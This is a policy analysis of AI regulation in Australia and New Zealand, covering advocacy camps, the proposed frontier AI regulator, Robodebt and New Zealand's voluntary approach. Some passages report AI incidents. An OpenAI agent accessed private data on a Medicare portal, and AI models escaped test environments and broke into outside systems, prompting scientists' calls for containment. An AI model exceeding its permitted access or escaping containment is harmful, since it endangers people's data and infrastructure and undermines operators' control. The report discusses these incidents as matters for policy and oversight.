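
It is also unclear how far the law would reach overseas. Albanese said it would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. OpenAI sells its services there, so the law could cover it wherever it trains its models. It is less clear whether a company "operates" in Australia if it has no office or customers there but publishes a model that Australians can download for free. Even with OpenAI, an Australian regulator would struggle to inspect an office in California without help from the company or the American government.

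The timetable has slipped slightly. The government had earlier aimed to introduce legislation by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027, according to UA.News. In November, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (Mayger, 2026) reported that the government was still writing the bills. Information Age expected more details of the standards by the end of the year and a bill in 2027.

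### What advocates had asked for

Advocates wanted many different things before July 2026. In 2024, the Senate committee on adopting AI recommended that the law treat general-purpose models as high-risk, so that their developers would face stricter testing and transparency requirements, according to TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk*. FST's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations* reported that the Finance Sector Union backed the committee's call for a dedicated law and for consultation with workers. The Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance, a union for journalists and performers, welcomed the proposal for laws against the theft of creative work, according to Mumbrella's *Parliamentary committee recommends laws to stop the theft*.

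In June 2026, Electronic Frontiers Australia's *Submission to the Senate Standing Committee on Environment and Communications* criticized the framework for AI and data centres as "voluntary, fragmented and ex post". "Ex post" means regulators act only after something has gone wrong.

| Request before July 2026 | Who asked | Government's position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated law for high-risk AI | Good Ancestors, Finance Sector Union | Promised a law for frontier companies and data centres, but not for high-risk uses such as hiring |
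| Testing and transparency duties for general-purpose models | Senate committee on adopting AI | Promised for frontier models |
| A public body able to enforce rules for frontier developers | Gradient Institute | Promised |
| Up to $100 million a year for the Institute | Kate Chaney | No such increase announced |
| Screening of imported synthetic DNA | Good Ancestors | Not among the announced duties |
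| Laws to stop AI companies from taking creative work | Media, Entertainment & Arts Alliance | Promised creators control, but hasn't chosen a method |
| Consultation with workers about AI | Finance Sector Union | Talks with employers and unions |
| Binding rules in place of voluntary ones | Electronic Frontiers Australia | Promised for data centres and frontier companies |
| A pause in frontier AI development | PauseAI Australia | Rejected |

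The government promised advocates of catastrophic-risk policy the enforcement body and testing duties they had wanted for years. People worried about biased hiring software or unfair credit decisions got much less, because the government never revived its 2024 proposal for duties on high-risk uses. All of these promises depend on a law that the government hasn't yet introduced to Parliament.

### Objections from industry and others

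Technology companies mostly welcomed the safety proposals in public. OpenAI told the October hearing that it would support compulsory incident reporting. After the committee's final report, Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* reported that several technology executives called the recommendations a solid start, provided the government acted on them. Companies can support a duty in general and still oppose its threshold or deadline, so their main objections may come once there is a draft bill.

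Kwon suggested that website owners were partly responsible. He called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated" and said Australian organizations should invest more in protecting their sites, because a criminal could use an agent to do deliberately what OpenAI's agent had done by accident. He was right about the risk, but weak security doesn't excuse a breach. The government partly agreed with him. Gallagher asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected website, and Burke said attackers were now using software flaws about 10 hours after their discovery, down from about two and a half years.

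Another common objection to regulation is that it drives investment away. Albanese tried to pre-empt this in July by arguing that a single national framework would speed up approvals and give investors certainty. His argument is more convincing for data centres, where a company might otherwise have to negotiate separately with federal, state and local authorities. Australia had no patchwork of frontier safety rules to replace, so the new duties there would add to companies' costs.

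The Australian Computer Society had a more practical concern about finding enough testers and investigators. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, also asked how anyone would know they could do the job. More money for the Institute would partly address these concerns, but the government had not promised any when it announced the regulator.

The fiercest dispute was over copyright. Annabelle Herd, head of the Australian Recording Industry Association, told the committee that under an opt-out scheme artists would be "the roadkill in the rush to this AI deal". According to SBS, it had emerged by July that Anthropic had lobbied the government for clarity on copyright in exchange for investing $21.6 billion in Australia. Jeff Bleich, Anthropic's envoy, replied at the hearing that the company had "never tried to dictate" Australia's copyright laws.

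In *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom*, the Australian Academy of Science argued that the committee had asked too little of AI companies, the opposite of the usual industry complaint. The academy proposed a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI companies and data centre operators to pay for public computing.

### Why the government changed its mind

The content of the July speech suggests that data centres and copyright prompted it. The breach can't explain the speech, because the government didn't hear about the breach until September. Public concern about data centres had already reached Parliament, and the Senate began an inquiry into them on 13 May, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial intelligence and data centres*. Data centres are also much more tangible to voters than misaligned models, because they are large buildings that use local water and power. Albanese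 said in November that the American midterm elections, which many observers treated as a vote on data centres and AI, had confirmed his view that AI companies needed a "social licence".

Creators probably influenced the speech too, since Albanese adopted their central demand in strong language. The evidence that unions in general influenced it is weaker. They got a forum, and Albanese talked a lot about good jobs, but he announced no new right for workers to be consulted.

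Public distrust made the return to binding rules politically safer. In a JWS Research survey in August, before the breach became public, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). But the government had dropped the guardrails even though earlier polls also found large majorities for regulation, so distrust alone doesn't explain the return.

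The breach best explains the November announcement. The government set up the review because of the breach, and the duty to report incidents addresses the exact failure that had embarrassed ministers. Albanese might have added some safety rules to his standards anyway, since his July media release mentioned safety. But without the breach, he probably would not have announced a regulator and possible criminal penalties only four months after a speech that hardly touched on frontier risk.

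AI companies then made the duties easier to adopt. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that independent evaluators work inside AI companies, and OpenAI said it would propose a way to report incidents to the American government. About a month later, the Australian committee recommended embedded experts and incident reporting. After that, an industry group could hardly claim such duties were unworkable. The opposition's support for the committee's letter also made it less likely that Labor would have to defend the rules alone.

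AI safety advocates seem to have influenced the content of the rules more than their timing. They had spent three years asking for independent testing and enforceable duties, so these ideas were familiar when ministers suddenly needed them. But the government had heard the same arguments in 2025 and rejected an AI Act, and in April 2026 it was still telling the Senate that existing laws were enough of a foundation. Rapid incident reporting, the duty most closely connected to the breach, was not among the six proposals in Good Ancestors' 2025 white paper.

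## Where do human rights advocates and catastrophic-risk advocates differ?

Human rights advocates worry mainly about how companies and governments already use automated systems to people's detriment, while catastrophic-risk advocates worry mainly about the harm more capable models could do to everyone. Advocates from both camps opposed the government's 2025 decision to rely on existing laws and supported the creation of the Institute. They disagree about which harms are most urgent, and therefore about whom the law should bind and how the Institute should spend its small budget.

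### What the rights groups want

The most detailed statement of the rights-based position is the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024), a response to Ed Husic's proposal. The commission, a public body that handles discrimination complaints, supported an AI Act but wanted it to refer directly to human rights because Australia has no federal human rights act. If a high-risk system limited someone's right to privacy, for example, its developer and the organization using it would have to justify the limit. The commission also wanted to combine general principles with an open-ended list of high-risk uses. An employer could see from the list that hiring software counted, and the principles could cover uses nobody had foreseen.

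The commission wanted to ban some uses, including sexual deepfakes and social scoring, in which a government or company rates people on their personal, financial and political conduct. It also asked for a moratorium on facial recognition in decisions with serious effects on people until Parliament passed a specific law. It also proposed an independent AI Commissioner to advise businesses, educate the public and help existing regulators. The commission had first proposed this office in 2021 as an "AI safety commissioner", according to iTnews' *Human Rights Commission calls for temporary ban on 'high-risk' govt facial recognition*. In the office's original name, "safety" referred mainly to how organizations use AI to make decisions about people, not to keeping control of powerful models.

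Reset.Tech Australia, which campaigns against digital threats to democracy, is more concerned with corporate power. Its *Response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia discussion paper* (2023) traced many online harms to a few companies' control of huge amounts of data, and argued for stronger privacy and competition law. It opposed voluntary codes because companies that behave badly can refuse to sign. Only eight platforms had signed Australia's code on misinformation, and Telegram was not one of them.

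Electronic Frontiers Australia wants a federal Human Rights Act, stronger privacy law and a pause in government deals with AI companies until binding rules are in force. The group also proposed that courts presume an AI system caused a harm unless the company shows otherwise. This would help a job applicant who suspects hiring software treated her unfairly but can't see how it works. The Human Rights Commission had warned that such applicants might face a burden of proof they could never meet.

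Electronic Frontiers Australia also wants data centre developers to engage with First Nations communities and seek their free, prior and informed consent. This demand is about how large projects affect communities, including their water. It is different from Indigenous data sovereignty, the idea that Indigenous peoples should control data about themselves.

Rights groups disagree about the government's National AI Plan. Digital Rights Watch said it "folds to Big Tech" (*Media Release*, 2025). But Nicholas Davis, co-director of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, thought it "correctly puts workers and communities at its centre", and urged the government to act on its promises (*Australia's National AI Plan*, 2025). His co-director, Edward Santow, is a former Human Rights Commissioner.

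### What Robodebt taught them

Robodebt automated the assessment and recovery of welfare debts from 2015 to 2019. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight.

Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she received benefits for the other half. Her $13,000, averaged over 26 fortnights, comes to $500 a fortnight. The system would calculate that she had failed to report $500 in every fortnight she was on benefits. She might have to find years-old payslips to show that she owed nothing.

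In 2019 the government conceded in court that it could not lawfully establish a debt this way. It later paid a $1.8 billion settlement, according to Biometric Update's *Australian commission calls for human rights law to curb AI bias*. Reset.Tech Australia wrote that the consequences for young people and families were often disastrous, and cited the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives.

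Robodebt used simple arithmetic that a spreadsheet could have done, and it didn't learn from data as modern AI does. It still harmed many people, because the government had power over their income and they couldn't easily challenge the result. This is why rights advocates don't judge a system's danger only by how capable it is. A law that covered only the most capable models would not have applied to Robodebt.

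Robodebt was unlawful at the time, yet it ran for about four years. Existing laws didn't protect people from it, which is a problem for the National AI Plan's reliance on such laws. But Robodebt is also an imperfect argument for an AI Act, which might not cover software this simple. It is a better argument for rules on all automated decisions, or for a Human Rights Act that makes public authorities consider people's rights before they build a system.

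Other groups have drawn different conclusions from Robodebt. AIIA, a technology industry association, warned in its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025) that badly managed automation can undermine public trust. Good Ancestors used Robodebt to argue that government needs more technical expertise. The problem persists. In June 2026, the UTS Human Technology Institute raised "serious concerns" about the scope of automated decisions in a bill on the national disability insurance scheme, according to its page *Our recent policy submissions*. It wanted the bill to protect human oversight and participants' right to a meaningful review.

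### Which harms come first?

Rights advocates put present harms first because these already have victims, many of whom have little power to defend themselves. The case for acting on these harms doesn't depend on forecasts. Digital Rights Watch pointed to biased AI in healthcare, fake nude images and chatbots that encourage suicide. Its head of policy, Tom Sulston, said a "wait-and-see approach" wasn't good enough when people were already suffering harm.

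Catastrophic-risk advocates can reply that the government could at least repay the money it took under Robodebt, but nobody could undo an engineered pandemic. Even a small chance of such a disaster could therefore deserve more attention than a common but limited harm.

How much more depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI causes a disaster that kills a tenth of Australia's 28 million people. The expected toll is 2,800 deaths (0.001 × 2.8 million). If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected toll is 28. Rights advocates can fairly object to giving a known harm lower priority because of such a guess, but ignoring the risk would be a serious mistake if the first figure is anywhere near right.

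A charity with a few staff has to specialize in human rights or catastrophic risk, but a parliament can address both. It can require employers to explain automated decisions and AI companies to test their models. Advocates for the two causes compete mainly for ministers' attention, drafting time and the small number of people who can examine an AI system.

### Should the law cover uses or models?

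A law based on the Human Rights Commission's list of high-risk uses would mostly regulate organizations that use AI for a particular purpose, such as hiring. Catastrophic-risk advocates are more interested in duties on the companies that develop the most capable models, regardless of how customers use those models. The two kinds of law would mostly address different problems.

| Case | Law on high-risk uses | Law on frontier developers |
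|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Applies only if it covers simple automation | Doesn't apply |
| Biased hiring software | Applies | Applies only to the underlying model, if a frontier company made it |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | Probably doesn't apply, because research on medicine spending isn't an obvious high-risk use | Applies |
| A chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen | Hard to apply, because the user can hide the purpose | Applies |

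The best argument for regulating uses is that the same model can be harmless in one setting and harmful in another. A developer in California can't know that an Australian employer will use its model to reject people with gaps in their work history. The best argument for regulating models is that a dangerous ability exists before anyone chooses a use for it, and one developer can reduce the danger for millions of users at once.

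Both camps are open to more than one kind of law. Good Ancestors' proposed AI Act would have bound companies that develop AI and those that deploy it. Electronic Frontiers Australia wants developers to test "high-impact" systems before release, with stricter duties where the risk is greater. But advocates who ask for "an AI Act" may want quite different laws, and a government could satisfy one camp while giving the other very little.

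### What should the Institute work on?

The disagreement was clearest on the day the government announced the Institute, when Michael Noetel and Alexander Saeri called for it to focus on severe frontier risks. According to Australians for AI Safety, Noetel argued that other parts of government already worked on current risks and AI adoption. Saeri agreed that the government should deal with all of AI's problems, but he did not think the Institute should deal with all of them.

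This argument about how to divide the work is strong because Australia already has regulators for privacy, consumer law and discrimination, and spreading the Institute's few specialists across every problem with AI could leave too few to test a frontier model properly.

The Human Technology Institute wanted the new body to have a broader role. Santow said it would be vital in giving technical expertise to policymakers, regulators and agencies introducing AI tools, and cited Robodebt as a warning (UTS Human Technology Institute (2025)). Davis wanted the body's designers to draw on the experience of the people most at risk when AI goes wrong.

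This is a good reply to Noetel, because a discrimination regulator may have the legal power to investigate hiring software but no staff who can examine how it works. Saying that present harms are another agency's job doesn't help if that agency can't do the job. Still, the government could solve this problem by giving regulators their own technical staff, while people who can test whether a frontier model deceives its operators are much rarer than people who can examine hiring software.

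The two sides also see AI companies differently. Noetel wanted a leader the companies would respect, while Davis stressed that the Institute must remain independent of vested interests. A legal right of access to models would make it easier to meet both demands. This is one reason the duty of independent evaluation announced in November 2026 matters to rights groups too.

Unions wanted yet another kind of institute. *AI Safety Institute to ensure AI company compliance* (Pollock, 2025) quotes Joseph Mitchell of the Australian Council of Trade Unions, who called the institute a "vital tool for all regulators" and welcomed its ability to hold developers to Australian law. He said AI developers had stolen too many livelihoods. Electronic Frontiers Australia had also called for an institute.

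The Institute had broad support, but its supporters expected different things from it. The government avoided choosing between them by including both frontier risks and everyday harms in the Institute's work. Most of the AI safety professionals whom Good Ancestors polled preferred a broad mission to one limited to catastrophic risks, so Noetel and Saeri's position was not the consensus in their field.

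### How far to trust evidence about future systems

Rights advocates can cite court cases, complaints and a royal commission, while the evidence of future catastrophe consists largely of experiments on current models and experts' estimates. Those estimates vary widely. Australians for AI Safety wrote in its November 2025 press release that leading researchers put the probability of catastrophic outcomes at 10% to 50%. The forecasters Noetel cited gave a much lower range. The two ranges may come from different groups of people and use different definitions and time periods, but the gap between them suggests that no single figure is very reliable.

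The same press release relied on AI companies' own reports that their latest models had crossed thresholds for helping people develop weapons of mass destruction. A company knows its model better than outsiders do, but it also chooses the tests and thresholds, so rights groups that distrust companies' promises have reason to be wary of these reports too.

Catastrophic-risk advocates can answer that waiting for the kind of evidence a royal commission produces would mean waiting for the disaster. Rights groups accept this reasoning in other cases. In July 2023, the same month as the first open letter from Australians for AI Safety, Reset.Tech Australia wanted the government to adopt the precautionary principle, under which lack of certainty about a serious risk is not a reason to do nothing. It also asked for duties to shut down systems that people could no longer effectively control. Loss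 of control has therefore never concerned only one camp, although Reset.Tech gave it much less space than data and corporate power.

### Shared opposition to the National AI Plan

Both camps thought the government was wrong to rely on existing laws. Good Ancestors and Digital Rights Watch had opposed delaying the guardrails, and the Australian Human Rights Commission later noted in *Technology* (2026) that an AI Act would have provided clear baseline protections for human rights. Joseph Davis, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Sydney's *Australia's National AI Plan released* (2025), said the plan was weakest on "both known and emerging risks".

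The Human Rights Commission also warned advocates that an AI Act would be "neither a panacea nor a timely solution". It wanted Parliament to keep passing narrower laws against urgent harms, like the one against sexual deepfakes. Most of the commission's 38 recommendations from 2021 had still not been acted on at the time. A campaign focused only on one large act could have left people unprotected for years, as the guardrails proposal later did.

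The two camps occasionally support each other's causes. For example, the chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia signed Good Ancestors' letter on synthetic DNA in 2026. But signing a letter takes little effort, and it doesn't show that either side would give up one of its own priorities to help the other.

### Toby Walsh and the scientists' letter

Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the AI institute of the University of New South Wales, shares concerns with both groups. His 2022 book *Machines Behaving Badly* covers problems such as biased algorithms, loss of privacy and autonomous weapons. In October 2026 he also signed an open letter on containing advanced AI.

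About 400 scientists from 34 countries signed the letter, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They wrote it after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into outside systems. They argued that developers needed stronger barriers around models as well as better-behaved models. As a first step, organizations should disconnect from the internet any models capable of cyber attacks, or "airgap" them (Karadeglija (2026), in *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*). An international body would set containment standards and keep a register of failures. Companies would have to report to it, and the public would eventually see the records.

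Walsh thought that the incidents so far had been relatively minor but that attacks on important infrastructure could be serious. He said isolating the test environment from the internet could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, according to UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body*. He compared the register to independent investigations of plane crashes, which let a whole industry learn from one company's mistake. He added that countries could share reports without adopting the same rules, according to the Arabic news site Arab48.

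None of this requires a belief that AI could wipe out humanity. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, didn't sign the letter and considers the incidents mainly engineering failures, not evidence of existential risk. Even if he is right, engineering failures are a good reason to build better barriers. The two camps can agree on containment more easily than on the probability of catastrophe, because containment addresses something that has already happened.

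The agreement is limited, because the proposed register would cover a breach like the one at the Medicare portal but not a biased hiring tool or another Robodebt. Neither of those would involve a system escaping, so rights groups would need a separate register for them, or a much broader one.

Walsh also criticized people whose support he needed. The day after OpenAI's Jason Kwon appeared before the Joint Select Committee, Walsh wrote in The Guardian that its members should have asked Kwon harder questions. When Walsh gave evidence on 21 October, Senator Jonno Duniam demanded to know why he hadn't sent the committee any questions to ask (Brookes (2026), in *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*).

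### Did the incidents of 2026 draw attention away from rights?

Rights advocates were already complaining of neglect before the public knew about the Medicare breach. When Anthony Albanese promised legislated AI standards in July, the Human Rights Commissioner, Lorraine Finlay, welcomed national leadership but thought an important element was missing. In *Government’s artificial intelligence regulation needs human rights at the centre*, she asked who would be accountable when something went wrong and whether people could understand and challenge decisions about them.

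Sue Barrett, a business leader and community activist, was harsher in *Australia's new AI rules protect data centres, not citizens* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026). She wrote that the announcement gave people no right to know when an automated system had made a decision about them, and no way to contest it. The 2024 guardrails would have provided both. She also reported that the industry minister and his assistant minister had met the Tech Council's chair, Scott Farquhar, in May 2025, but admitted that this didn't prove the meeting had decided anything. Good Ancestors also had good access to the assistant minister's office that year, but it too failed to save the guardrails.

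Less than a week after the speech, ministers promised a framework for automated decisions in federal agencies. This partly answered Barrett's criticism, but the promise didn't cover private employers or banks and hadn't yet created any rights.

This neglect of rights began before the government knew of the breach, so the incidents didn't cause it. But they probably made it easier to continue, because ministers could now announce tough rules on AI without returning to high-risk uses. The breach also provided an Australian example of frontier risk that journalists could easily understand, whereas a person rejected by biased software may never find out that bias was the reason.

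In other ways the incidents narrowed the gap. An AI agent that reads private files on a government health portal raises concerns about both privacy and loss of control. In June, before the breach was public, Electronic Frontiers Australia had asked for an independent "AI Safety Commission" that could require pre-release testing and incident reports. The government later proposed very similar powers over frontier companies, though Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted them to cover many more systems.

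Besides its proposals on frontier companies, the Joint Select Committee's final report recommended a "proportionate, risk-based framework" for developing and deploying AI, with penalties, according to Piper Alderman. Such a framework could extend the law to hiring, credit and welfare decisions, but the government hasn't said that it will. Barrett will judge the 2027 bill by whether it restores the protections in the abandoned guardrails. Catastrophic-risk advocates could support a right to challenge automated decisions while compromising little of their own agenda, and they may want support from the unions and rights groups when the bill reaches the Senate.

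## Why does New Zealand regulate AI lightly and have so few safety organizations?

New Zealand has no AI Act, no safety institute and no plan like Australia's for binding rules on frontier AI. Ministers decided in 2024 that businesses were using too little AI and that new rules could hold them back further. The country also has only about 5.3 million people, too few to support many specialist charities. Population alone doesn't explain the lack of a safety institute, though, because Singapore has one and a similar population.

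### The 2024 decision against an AI Act

Judith Collins, then the technology minister, set out the policy in a June 2024 Cabinet paper, the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence*. She wanted ministers to regulate AI only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks", and to prefer existing laws to a separate AI Act.

She argued that New Zealand's laws on privacy, consumer protection and human rights already applied to AI because they set out general principles, and that Parliament could update them. She also thought AI had so many uses that rules based on "speculated harms" could be too broad and reduce productivity. If problems arose, she preferred voluntary guidance, industry codes, technical standards and audits. A Cabinet committee agreed on 26 June, according to its minutes (MBIE, *Approach and Work on Artificial Intelligence*,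 2024).

As in Australia, waiting for evidence of harm before regulating suits ordinary uses of AI better than catastrophic risk. Collins's exception for "acute risks" could cover a possible catastrophe, but she didn't define the term. She warned her colleagues that AI could make it easier to cause harm, and left that problem to the prime minister's department, which coordinates work on technology and national security.

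Collins blamed the slow uptake of AI partly on uncertainty about future rules, but some of her evidence suggests that small businesses may want rules sooner. In a survey by the accounting software company Xero, 78% of respondents from New Zealand small businesses worried that AI was moving faster than regulation.

### "Investing with Confidence"

Collins's successor, Shane Reti, published a national AI strategy in July 2025. New Zealand had been the only OECD country without one. Reti had complained to Cabinet in MBIE's *Going for Growth* (2025) that this hurt the country in international rankings, many of which count whether a country has a strategy. New Zealand was 35th out of 36 in one of them. The strategy came with no new money, and Reti described it as "symbolically important".

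In his foreword to MBIE's *New Zealand's Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Reti wrote that generative AI could add NZ$76 billion to the economy by 2038, or more than 15% of GDP. The estimate comes from Microsoft, which sells AI. Reti's Cabinet paper gave a similar figure as the most that AI might add ("up to $75 billion"), but the foreword omitted "up to". Relative to the economy, Microsoft's estimate is more than three times the Australian Productivity Commission's estimate of 4.3%, although the two cover different periods. Neither estimate measures the value of regulating AI lightly.

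MBIE argued that New Zealand should concentrate on using AI, because building the underlying models can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It cited a survey in which 68% of small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI, compared with 38% in Australia that weren't planning to adopt it. To encourage businesses to use AI, the government promised stable policy and the removal of unwanted legal barriers. Reti also asked Cabinet to commit to rules "no more restrictive than comparator countries in the OECD". This limits how strict the rules can be without setting a minimum, but the limit rises if those countries adopt stricter rules. If Australia, an OECD member, passes its planned law on frontier AI, New Zealand could copy it without breaking the commitment.

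MBIE wrote almost nothing about severe risks. It discussed privacy, security, bias and human oversight, but not loss of control, AI-assisted weapons or a safety institute. Its only reference to disaster was a complaint that media coverage of "dystopian scenarios" added to businesses' doubts about whether AI was worth the money. New Zealand has adopted the OECD's AI Principles, which include "robustness, security and safety", but MBIE believed that following them required no rules beyond existing law.

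Business groups were enthusiastic about the national AI strategy, while critics called it a "dangerous path forward", according to RNZ's *Government unveils its first-ever national artificial intelligence strategy* (2025). Many of the universities, research institutes and industry bodies that had seen a draft wanted the government to do more through policy and investment.

### Voluntary guidance and gaps in the law

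MBIE published 42 pages of guidance for businesses with the strategy, on topics such as detecting bias and measuring a model's accuracy. The guidance is voluntary, as an article republished by NZCity pointed out. Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington, called New Zealand one of "the most relaxed nations" on AI regulation (Lensen (2025), in *New AI strategy is long on ‘economic opportunity’ but short on managing*). The Government Chief Digital Officer updated separate guidance on generative AI for public servants in February 2025. That June, the officer appointed a panel of outside experts, according to Buddle Findlay's *Government Releases New Zealand's First AI Strategy*.

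Existing law can still produce binding rules. The Privacy Commissioner, for example, has issued a code for biometric technology, such as facial recognition, under the Privacy Act. The commissioner agreed with ministers that New Zealand didn't yet need an AI-specific law. But in a comment he asked Reti to include in the 2025 Cabinet paper, he wrote that he hadn't seen any analysis of where existing laws worked and where they left gaps. He suggested starting by updating the Privacy Act.

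This criticism is hard for the government to dismiss because it is consistent with the government's own approach of relying on existing laws. The government can only know whether those laws are enough if somebody checks what they cover. The Productivity Commission also wanted Australia to rely on existing laws, but it recommended reviewing them for gaps first.

Deepfakes are one example of what such a review might find. In Science Media Centre's *AI experts call for more regulation*, Cassandra Mudgway, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, explained that New Zealand's offence of making an intimate visual recording doesn't neatly cover them. The offence requires the victim to be in a place where she could reasonably expect privacy, but a computer-generated image of her was never recorded in any place. Australia's 2024 law covers fake sexual images as well as real ones.

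Lensen gave a different example in The Spinoff's *Politicians are happy to use AI. Are they willing to regulate it?* New Zealanders have a legal right to information about official decisions that affect them, such as the outcome of an accident compensation claim. That right is much less useful if an AI system helped make the decision and can't explain how.

### The experts' open letter

In an open letter published on 1 September 2025, Lensen, Mudgway and Chris McGavin asked Prime Minister Christopher Luxon and opposition leader Chris Hipkins to work together on AI regulation that would become stricter as the risk increased. McGavin's example was that a spell checker would face few requirements compared with a facial recognition tool. They also wanted a national body to oversee AI. More than 20 AI experts signed the letter, according to IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation*. By February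 2026, more than 800 people had signed, The Spinoff's *Flight of the Conchords and AI* reports.

The letter is mainly about harms that AI already causes, such as fraud, biased decisions and sexual deepfakes, which makes it closer to the work of Australia's rights groups than to that of its catastrophic-risk advocates. Lensen and McGavin run an AI consultancy that might gain clients from new rules, as Lensen disclosed, but anyone can check the legal gaps they describe.

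The letter had little effect on the government, and the Greens were the only party that signed it. In *NZ's approach to AI continues to favour slop over substance* (May 2026), McGavin, Lensen and Mudgway described the national response to AI's harms as "largely non-existent". They also criticized the government for not sending an observer to that year's international summit on military AI, though New Zealand had attended previous summits. They mentioned "other AI safety risks" only briefly, as a long-term problem that the country had yet to consider.

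### Māori data and the Treaty

Many Māori, the Indigenous people of New Zealand, support Indigenous data sovereignty. Their case draws on the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. In 2024 Collins told Cabinet that the government might have Treaty obligations when it used or developed AI. But after meeting a group of tribal leaders who work on data, she concluded that the main danger for Māori was missing out on better services.

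*New Zealand's AI strategy to drive economic growth* (Wilson, 2025) reported that some people were worried because MBIE didn't mention the Treaty in the strategy. MBIE did acknowledge that companies could train models on Māori cultural knowledge without consent. In response, the government promised only that an agency was "exploring ways" to prevent commercial misuse.

Kevin Shedlock, a Māori computer scientist who signed the open letter, wants Māori, as a Treaty partner, to share in governing AI. He warned that people could use AI to fake videos of Māori leaders or spread false accounts of the Treaty, and that overseas developers might build systems without understanding how tribes make decisions.

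The strategy includes an example of what Māori control can achieve. Te Hiku Media, a Māori charity, built a speech recognition model that transcribes Māori with 92% accuracy. If a foreign company copied the same kind of recordings for its own model, the community could lose control of them and the chance to earn money from them. Privacy law mainly protects individuals, so it may not protect knowledge that belongs to a whole tribe. Foreign governments are unlikely to write rules for this, so New Zealand can't simply wait for rules to copy.

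### Is it worth writing rules for foreign companies?

David Seymour leads ACT, a right-wing party in the governing coalition. In a 2026 interview, he accepted that New Zealand could regulate AI at home but thought it unrealistic to try to influence the global industry. He said the country's "best play" was to be "a fast follower", according to the Otago Daily Times' *AI enters election campaign arena*.

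The case for light regulation is fairly strong for frontier models. New Zealand is a tiny market, so a company that disliked its rules could withhold a product and lose few sales. New Zealanders would lose the product, and the company would go on developing the same model. They can also benefit from other countries' laws without passing their own. If Australian rules lead OpenAI to fix a dangerous model, people in Auckland will probably use the fixed version too.

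Even some critics of the strategy partly agree. Alistair Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington who signed the open letter, doesn't think New Zealand needs its own act to govern how multinational companies develop AI. He would leave that to coalitions of countries, but he wants a national body to coordinate laws on how people use AI in New Zealand and to represent the country abroad. Governments increasingly discuss AI safety through their AI safety institutes, so New Zealand, which has none, misses some of those discussions.

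Knott's position is more convincing than Seymour's because a country that waits for others to regulate doesn't get all the benefits of their laws. If an AI agent broke into a New Zealand health website, the developer might have to report attacks to the Australian government under Australia's planned law, but that law would not require it to warn New Zealand's government. Complying with a reporting duty costs companies little, so a New Zealand one would be unlikely to drive them away. To follow other countries quickly, New Zealand would also need officials who understand foreign rules well enough to adapt them.

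A small country can sometimes lead through diplomacy. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on worshippers in Christchurch in 2019, New Zealand and France persuaded governments and technology companies to join the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments on terrorist content online. Scoop's *Could NZ's next Christchurch Call be a push for fairer, safer AI?* suggests a similar effort for AI. This success may be hard to repeat, because the attack gave New Zealand a moral authority on online extremism that it doesn't have on frontier models.

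### Who works on catastrophic risk?

No New Zealand organization seems to have paid staff who work mainly on catastrophic AI risk. Nobody appears to publish figures on how many people work on it or how much donors give. The visible community is mostly volunteers in the Christchurch group and around the Auckland and Wellington meetups.

A few academics and other professionals contribute to AI safety alongside their usual work. In 2024, a sub-committee of the AI Forum, an association with more than 230 member organizations, commented on the interim version of the *International AI Safety Report*. According to NZTech, the sub-committee included Michael Witbrock of the University of Auckland, the consultant Karaitiana Taiuru and employees of telecoms and engineering companies.

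Some New Zealand researchers treat AI as one of several technologies that need watching. Peter Gluckman and Hema Sridhar of Koi Tū, a research centre, led the writing of a framework for evaluating fast-developing digital technologies, including language models. The International Science Council released it the week before the 2023 Bletchley summit, according to Koi Tū's *Call for framework to evaluate new AI tech*.

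The government is about to spend much more on AI research, but mostly for purposes other than safety. MBIE's *Call for Proposals for the Artificial Intelligence Research Platform* offers up to NZ$70 million over seven years, probably to a single group. According to MBIE's *Concepts selected for AI Research Platform*, one shortlisted concept, from the University of Auckland, includes large simulations to test whether AI agents are reliable and aligned with New Zealand values. These simulations are relevant to safety, but the concept's title describes the agents as a "productivity multiplier".

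A small amount of private money supports criticism of AI policy. Lensen won a 2026 award for academics who act as a "critic and conscience of society" (Universities New Zealand's *Debating the future of AI and entrepreneurship wins academics Critic and Conscience* (2026)). A local charity, the Gama Foundation, funds the award, but it supports an individual academic rather than an organization.

### How much does size explain?

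| | Australia | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 28 million | 5.3 million |
| Government safety institute | About A$7.5 million a year | None |
| Charity working mainly on catastrophic AI risk | Good Ancestors, with revenue of A$695,000 in 2023 | None known |
| Access to parliament | Two select committees on AI since 2024; crossbench votes in the Senate | A cross-party group of MPs on AI; no upper house |
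| Binding rules for frontier companies | Promised | Not planned |

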